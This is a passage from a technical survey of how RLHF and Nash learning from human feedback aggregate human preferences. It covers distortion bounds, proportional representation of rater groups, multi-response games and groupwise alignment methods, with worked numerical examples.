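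The second problem arises only when the contest is close. When the original lottery is unique, a sufficiently close copy of a response can take probability from it, but their combined probability barely changes. How close the copy must be depends on the margins, so no fixed standard of similarity works for all sets of responses. For RLHF, Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Ariel Procaccia's team that gives less weight to responses in crowded regions. It makes the rewards robust to near-copies, but developers first have to choose a measure of similarity.

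### Average utility

A majority can prefer a response only slightly while a minority strongly dislikes it. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, therefore asked how much average utility a method can lose when it sees only comparisons. In their model, each rater assigns each response a utility u between 0 and 1, and picks y over y' with probability

σ(η(u(y) − u(y')))

The parameter η is the choice sharpness. At η = 5, a rater picks a response with utility 1 over a response with utility 0 in 99.3% of comparisons, but picks the better response in only 62% of comparisons when the gap is 0.1. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves.

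The randomness in raters' choices helps because it reveals how strongly they feel. In the earlier five-voter example, suppose the two red supporters value red at 1, green at 0.5 and blue at 0, while the other three voters value blue at 1, red at 0.9 and green at 0. Red then has an average utility of 0.94 and blue 0.6. At η = 5, the blue supporters choose almost at random between blue and red, so red wins 62% of all comparisons with blue and NLHF returns red. At η = 50, nearly every choice follows the voter's ranking, and NLHF returns blue, while RLHF returns red, which has the higher average utility. In the classical setting, where choices always follow rankings, even the best randomised rule has a distortion that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of options.

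To bound the loss, Gölz and colleagues enclose the S-shaped curve σ between straight lines. Write U(y) for the average utility of y, and let c = σ(η) − 1/2. Then

P(y over y') − 1/2 ≤ (η/4)·U(y) − c·U(y')

Here η/4 is the slope of the curve at its steepest point, where the two utilities are equal. The smaller number c is the slope of the line from that point to the point where the utilities differ by 1. Because the bound is linear in the utilities, it still holds when averaged over raters and two policies' responses.

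The NLHF policy wins at least half of its comparisons against every rival, including the policy with the highest average utility. Putting these two policies into the bound gives

0 ≤ (η/4)·U(NLHF) − c·U(best)

and therefore

U(best)/U(NLHF) ≤ (η/4)/c = (η/2)(1 + e^(−η))/(1 − e^(−η))

At η = 5 the right-hand side is about 2.53, so the average utility can fall to about 39% of the best. The guarantee is 92% at η = 1 and 20% at η = 10. For large η the bound is close to η/2, which Gölz and colleagues write as (1/2 + o(1))η, where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as η grows.

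No method can guarantee more from one comparison per rater. Gölz and colleagues prove this by constructing a population that splits 50–50 on every pair of responses. At η = 5, for example, about 2.5% of raters value response a at 1 and every other response at 0, while the rest value a at 0 and every other response at 0.01. The few strong preferences exactly balance the many weak ones. Response a has 2.53 times the average utility of any other response, but no method can identify it from these comparisons alone. Collecting several comparisons from each rater could help, because a method could then link each rater's answers. But the same limit still applies to NLHF, RLHF and any other rule that gives a response no more than an equal share of probability if it loses to every other response by majority.

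Without a KL constraint, the distortion of RLHF is at least (1 − o(1))η and at most a constant times η². The upper bound is the square of NLHF's, or about 6.4 at η = 5. The proof has to use the straight-line bound twice because a Borda winner does well against the average candidate but not necessarily against the best one. RLHF's worst case is provably worse than NLHF's at every η, but RLHF can still do better for a particular population, as it does for the five voters at η = 50.

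A KL constraint makes RLHF's worst case much worse. In a construction by Gölz and colleagues, response c appears in nearly all the comparisons, but the reference policy almost never produces it. The trained policy must in effect choose between a and b, whose rewards come almost entirely from comparisons with c. Take η = 10 and suppose that 99.97% of raters value a at 0.1, b at 0 and c at 1, while the other 0.03% value only b, at 1. Nearly everyone in the majority picks c over either alternative, so the minority's votes are enough to give b a slightly higher win rate against c than a has. RLHF therefore chooses b, even though the average utility of a is about 330 times higher. In constructions of this kind, the loss grows exponentially with η.

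NLHF avoids this mistake by using the direct comparison between a and b. Its bound is the same for any reference policy and KL limit, provided the benchmark is the best policy within that limit. The bound also holds for the KL penalty used in practice, with the benchmark restricted to policies no further from the reference policy than the trained one. The construction depends on a large mismatch between the responses developers compare and those the reference policy produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do under a KL constraint when the two distributions match.

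The guarantee assumes that all raters' utilities share a scale from 0 to 1, that raters' choices are equally sensitive to differences in utility, and that developers have enough comparisons of every pair. It also assumes that training finds the equilibrium separately for each prompt. Even then, it covers only the average utility of the whole population. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) notes that it does not extend to subgroups. A policy that gives 90% of raters a utility of 1 and the rest 0 has an average of 0.9, well within the bound.

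## Whether the equilibrium represents minorities, from mid-2025 to 2026

When raters split 51/49 between two responses, NLHF and RLHF without a KL penalty both give the majority's response every time. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) begin their case against both methods with such a near-tie in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*. They object that the policy ignores almost half the population and that a tiny error in the estimated preferences can reverse its choice.

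The diversity and smoothness that Munos and colleagues described depended on a Condorcet cycle, and even in a cycle the probabilities can be far from proportional to the share of raters who favour each option. Suppose 45% of raters rank a, b, c; 30% rank b, c, a; and 25% rank c, a, b. Then a beats b by a margin of 0.4, b beats c by 0.5, and c beats a by 0.1. The three-option formula assigns 50% to a, 10% to b and 40% to c. Option c gets four times the probability of b, although fewer raters rank it first.

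### Proportionality as an axiom

Kim and colleagues group raters by their first choice. Their main axiom, population-proportional alignment, requires each group's favourite to be chosen with probability at least α times the group's share of raters, where α is above zero and may depend on the population. Exact proportionality means α = 1. The axiom does not take second or lower choices into account.

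Another of their axioms limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. The probability of the group's favourite response must stay below a fixed linear function of the group's size, which reaches 100% only when the group is the whole population. They also add two standard axioms, monotonicity and Pareto efficiency. Under monotonicity, a response never loses probability because some raters move it up their rankings. Under Pareto efficiency, if everyone prefers one response to another, it gets at least as much probability.

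| Rule | Monotonicity | Pareto efficiency | Proportionality | Bounded manipulation | Computable from pairwise data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda (RLHF) | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Maximal lottery (NLHF) | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Random dictatorship | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kim and colleagues' rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A small change to the three-group example shows how the maximal lottery violates monotonicity. Suppose 5% of all raters, taken from the 25% group, rank c, b, a instead of c, a, b. Response a then has a probability of 56%. If these raters move a above b, its probability falls to 50%. As in the earlier cycles, a bigger win for a over b moves probability to c, which beats a.

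Manipulation can have a much larger effect. In an example by Kim and colleagues, three groups with shares of about 34.3%, 32.3% and 33.3% each care only about their own favourite response. The first group's favourite is the Condorcet winner and gets 100% of the probability. If the third group, which is indifferent between the other two responses, claims to prefer the second group's favourite to the first group's, it creates a cycle and raises its own favourite from 0% to 94%.

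### Estimating group sizes from pairwise data

Random dictatorship picks one rater at random and gives that rater's favourite response. Each favourite's probability therefore equals its group's share exactly. But a method that sees only pairwise percentages cannot compute it, as Kim and colleagues show with two populations:

- A third of raters rank a, b, c; a third rank b, a, c; and a third rank c, a, b.
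- Two thirds rank a, b, c, and one third rank c, b, a.

In both populations, a beats b, a beats c and b beats c, each by two to one. Random dictatorship would select each response with probability one third in one population, but in the other it would select a with probability two thirds, c with probability one third, and never b.

The data still limits how large each group can be. Everyone who ranks a response first prefers it to every alternative, so that group cannot be larger than the response's lowest win rate. Kim and colleagues make each response's probability proportional to this lowest win rate, u. In both populations above, u is 2/3 for a and 1/3 each for b and c, so the policy's probabilities are 50% for a and 25% each for b and c. In either population, each response's probability is at least three quarters of the share of people who rank it first. In the 45/30/25 example, the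 lowest win rates are 45%, 30% and 25%. Because these limits add up to 100%, they must be the true shares, and the policy is exactly proportional.

In general, the method guarantees each group a fraction 1/(sum of all u) of its share, and developers can calculate this fraction from the data. The fraction can be very low when there are many responses. With M responses, no method based on pairwise data can guarantee more than 2/M of each group's share in every population. If every pair splits 50–50, the data gives no reason to favour any response, so each gets 1/M. Yet half the raters may rank the same response first while the other half rank it last.

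The method also loses the maximal lottery's resistance to copies, which is a practical drawback for language models. If a copy of the majority's response is added to the 51/49 example and raters split evenly between the copy and the original, the lowest win rates become 50%, 50% and 49%. The original and the copy together then get 67% of the probability, up from 51% for the original alone.

Proportionality also conflicts with always choosing a Condorcet winner. With two responses, the Condorcet rule gives the minority's favourite zero probability, so no method can satisfy both. Kim and colleagues compromise by making each response's probability proportional to u · exp(βu). At β = 0 this is their original rule, and as β grows it approaches always picking the Condorcet winner when there is one. For the 51/49 split, β = 10 gives the majority's response a 56% probability.

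They tested the compromise on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, sampling 100,000 comparisons per run. The table shows win rates against a uniformly random choice of film and the fraction of its share that the worst-represented group received.

| Method | Win rate | Worst-represented group |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 77.8% | 0% |
| NLHF | 77.1% | 0% |
| Proportional rule, β = 0 | 59.9% | 48.7% |

As β increased, the win rate rose to 77.8% and the worst group's fraction fell to zero. The win-rate measure suits RLHF because a film's win rate against a random film is its Borda score. Groups gained less by misreporting their preferences than in the three-group example. Misreporting raised the probability of a group's favourite by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 points under NLHF and less than 0.1 points under the compromise at β = 1.

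The evidence from language models is weaker. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters to name a favourite colour, using 1,000 simulated raters and ten colours. Even at β = 0, the worst-represented group got only 8.8% of its share, and the model won 62% of comparisons with the original model. A model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model, won 86% and gave the worst-represented group nothing. The differences were smaller on general instructions, where GPT-4.1 simulated two groups of 80% and 20%. When the groups differed in expertise, the worst-represented group got 14.3% of its share under the proportional rule and 13.2% under DPO. The language model tests did not include NLHF.

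### Changing the payoff of the game

Kim and colleagues compute their policy without a game. Shi and colleagues investigated whether a game with a different payoff could have a chosen target distribution as its equilibrium. When a Bradley–Terry model with rewards r(y) fits the preferences, their target gives each response y a probability proportional to exp(r(y)). With two responses, these probabilities match the vote shares, so a 51/49 split gives a 51/49 policy.

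They proved that no payoff can do this under the following conditions:

- The payoff for two different responses is a smooth function of the ratio between their target probabilities. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a pairwise comparison reveals this ratio.
- The payoff for two identical responses is constant.
- Neither depends on the number of possible responses.
- The target must be the only equilibrium, whatever the target is.

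A solution exists without the third condition. Let π be the target distribution and n the number of possible responses. A player who gives y against y' receives n − 1 if the two responses are the same and −π(y')/π(y) otherwise. A player who follows π then has an expected payoff of zero against every response. But n is enormous and unknown for a language model.

RLHF can reach the same target more easily. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 1, its optimal policy is proportional to exp(r(y)), so when a single reward describes the population, RLHF can preserve the spread of opinion more exactly than an unpenalised game. Shi and colleagues credit an earlier paper by Jiancong Xiao and colleagues with a modified form of RLHF designed for this purpose.

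### Showing each user several responses

A policy that answers differently each time could serve a minority by offering several responses to choose from. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) study a model that draws k responses to each prompt, from which the user picks one. They measure how often a random user finds at least one of the k responses as good as a rival's single response. They want this rate to approach 100% against every rival as k grows.

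NLHF guarantees 50% at k = 1, the best possible, but drawing more responses may add almost nothing. In the 51/49 case, its policy produces k copies of the majority's response, so a rival that gives the minority's response still wins with 49% of users, however large k is. Cai and Zheng prove that for any small ε, there is a population for which NLHF's guarantee is at most 1/2 + ε for every k.

They propose a game with k + 1 players. Each player chooses a policy and tries to produce a response that the user prefers to all k responses from the others. The game has an equilibrium in which everyone uses the same policy, and a short argument gives its guarantee:

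- When all k + 1 responses come from the same policy, symmetry means that any one player wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time.
- In equilibrium, no rival policy can do better than this against the other k players.
- The k responses therefore match or beat any rival at least k/(k + 1) of the time.

The guaranteed rate is 75% with three responses and 90% with nine, and no method can guarantee a higher rate for all populations. In the 51/49 case with k = 2, the equilibrium policy gives the majority's response only slightly more than half the time.

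This guarantee protects only groups above a certain size. A policy that meets it must sometimes produce any response that more than 1/(k + 1) of users rank first, so a group of 10% is guaranteed inclusion only when k is at least 10. The guarantee also weakens when users see fewer responses than planned. A policy trained for four draws has a guarantee of only 20% if the user sees one, compared with 50% for NLHF. Training is also harder. For k above 1, Cai and Zheng know of no general proof that self-play converges to an equilibrium, although they show that if gradient-based self-play converges, it converges to an equilibrium.

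### Different policies for known groups

Many chatbots have information about the user, such as saved instructions or earlier conversations. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* uses such information to give different users different distributions over responses. If users fall into groups that don't overlap, developers can run NLHF separately in each. But a user can belong to several overlapping groups, such as women and people over 60, and still receives only one response. Training a policy for every combination of K groups could require 2^K policies, each with little data.

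The proposed method, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), keeps one distribution and one weight for each group. Each user receives a weighted mixture of their groups' distributions. After each comparison, the algorithm updates the distributions and weights of all groups that contain the rater. With enough comparisons, no fixed distribution does better on average than the resulting policy among the members of any group. The average-utility guarantee of Gölz and colleagues then applies to every group at once, with each group's own best fixed distribution as the benchmark. The guaranteed fraction approaches 100% when members of a group share a favourite. The data needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups but is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group.

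One experiment used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, with six overlapping groups defined by characteristics such as age, gender and coffee expertise. The researchers simulated one comparison per person from the ratings and measured distortion on people left out of training. A second experiment had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" as sixteen different personas. The table shows the average distortion for the worst-off group. A distortion of 1 means the group does as well as it would under its best fixed distribution.

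| Method | Coffee | Sky answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Uniformly random choice | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee study, NLHF served the worst-off group less well than choosing a coffee at random. Learning a single distribution for everyone raised average utility across the whole population but lowered it in several subgroups. Random choice did badly in the other study partly because two of the six answers were factually wrong.

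These tests are small, and the researchers chose the coffee groups by judgement after seeing some of the data. In practice, developers would have to name the groups in advance and know which ones each user belongs to. A minority within a named group has no guarantee of its own, and neither does one that belongs to no named group except the whole population.

### Which kinds of pluralism a maximal lottery can provide

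"Pluralistic alignment" covers several aims. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), which Kim and colleagues summarise:

- Overton pluralism: the model presents the range of reasonable responses.
- Steerable pluralism: the model can adapt to particular attributes or perspectives.
- Distributional pluralism: the model's responses follow the distribution of views in a population.

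A maximal lottery does not provide distributional pluralism, as the 51/49 and 45/30/25 examples show. It can produce an Overton-style answer if most raters prefer a response that sets out several views, but the rule does not favour such responses. It fits steerable pluralism best, because NLHF treats each prompt separately and a prompt that specifies a perspective can therefore have its own winner. This works only if the comparisons for that prompt come from people who hold the perspective or can judge on their behalf.

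Proportionality is not necessarily desirable. Shi and colleagues call it "a natural requirement" that a model give the Condorcet winner when there is one, since a majority would prefer it to any other response. Proportional sampling doesn't match responses to the people who want them. If raters split 80/20, always giving the majority's response satisfies 80% of them. Sampling in proportion satisfies 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% on average, and members of the minority still get the majority's response four times out of five. In the college advice example, a proportional chatbot would mention the Pell Grant to a random fifth of students, whatever their income. If some raters prefer a false or dangerous answer, few developers would want the model to give it in proportion to the number of raters who prefer it.

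High average utility is another legitimate aim, and NLHF has the best worst-case guarantee for it. But its advantage over RLHF is smaller than it appeared in 2025. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026), Kazusato Oko and colleagues proved that RLHF with a cap on rewards has a distortion of order η if developers draw both compared responses from the reference policy. NLHF's bound is about η/2, so the two differ by at most a constant factor in that setting.

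Halpern and colleagues point out that average utility does not reflect how utility is distributed. A response worth 2 to everyone has the same average as one worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the rest. Multiplying the utilities instead of adding them would favour the equal response. One comparison per rater is not enough to tell which response is the equal one, but two can be enough to recover the different types of rater, under some assumptions about the structure of their preferences.

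Halpern and colleagues' survey presents NLHF as a way to handle cycles and achieve high average utility, but for pluralistic alignment it discusses other methods, chiefly training several reward models. Developers usually group raters by demographics or by patterns in their answers, then fit a reward to each group. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), by four of the same researchers, proposes an alternative that needs no information about who the raters are. It fits a small set of rewards so that the fraction scoring one response above another matches the fraction of raters who prefer that response. A chatbot could then show one response for each reward, combine them into a consensus statement, use the reward that best fits the user, or pick one at random.

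Several rewards can represent disagreements that a single reward hides, but pairwise percentages don't determine which set of rewards is correct. For example, three equally weighted rewards perfectly fit the data from the two populations that random dictatorship cannot distinguish, and so do two rewards with weights of two thirds and one third. Only one of these sets includes a group whose favourite is b.
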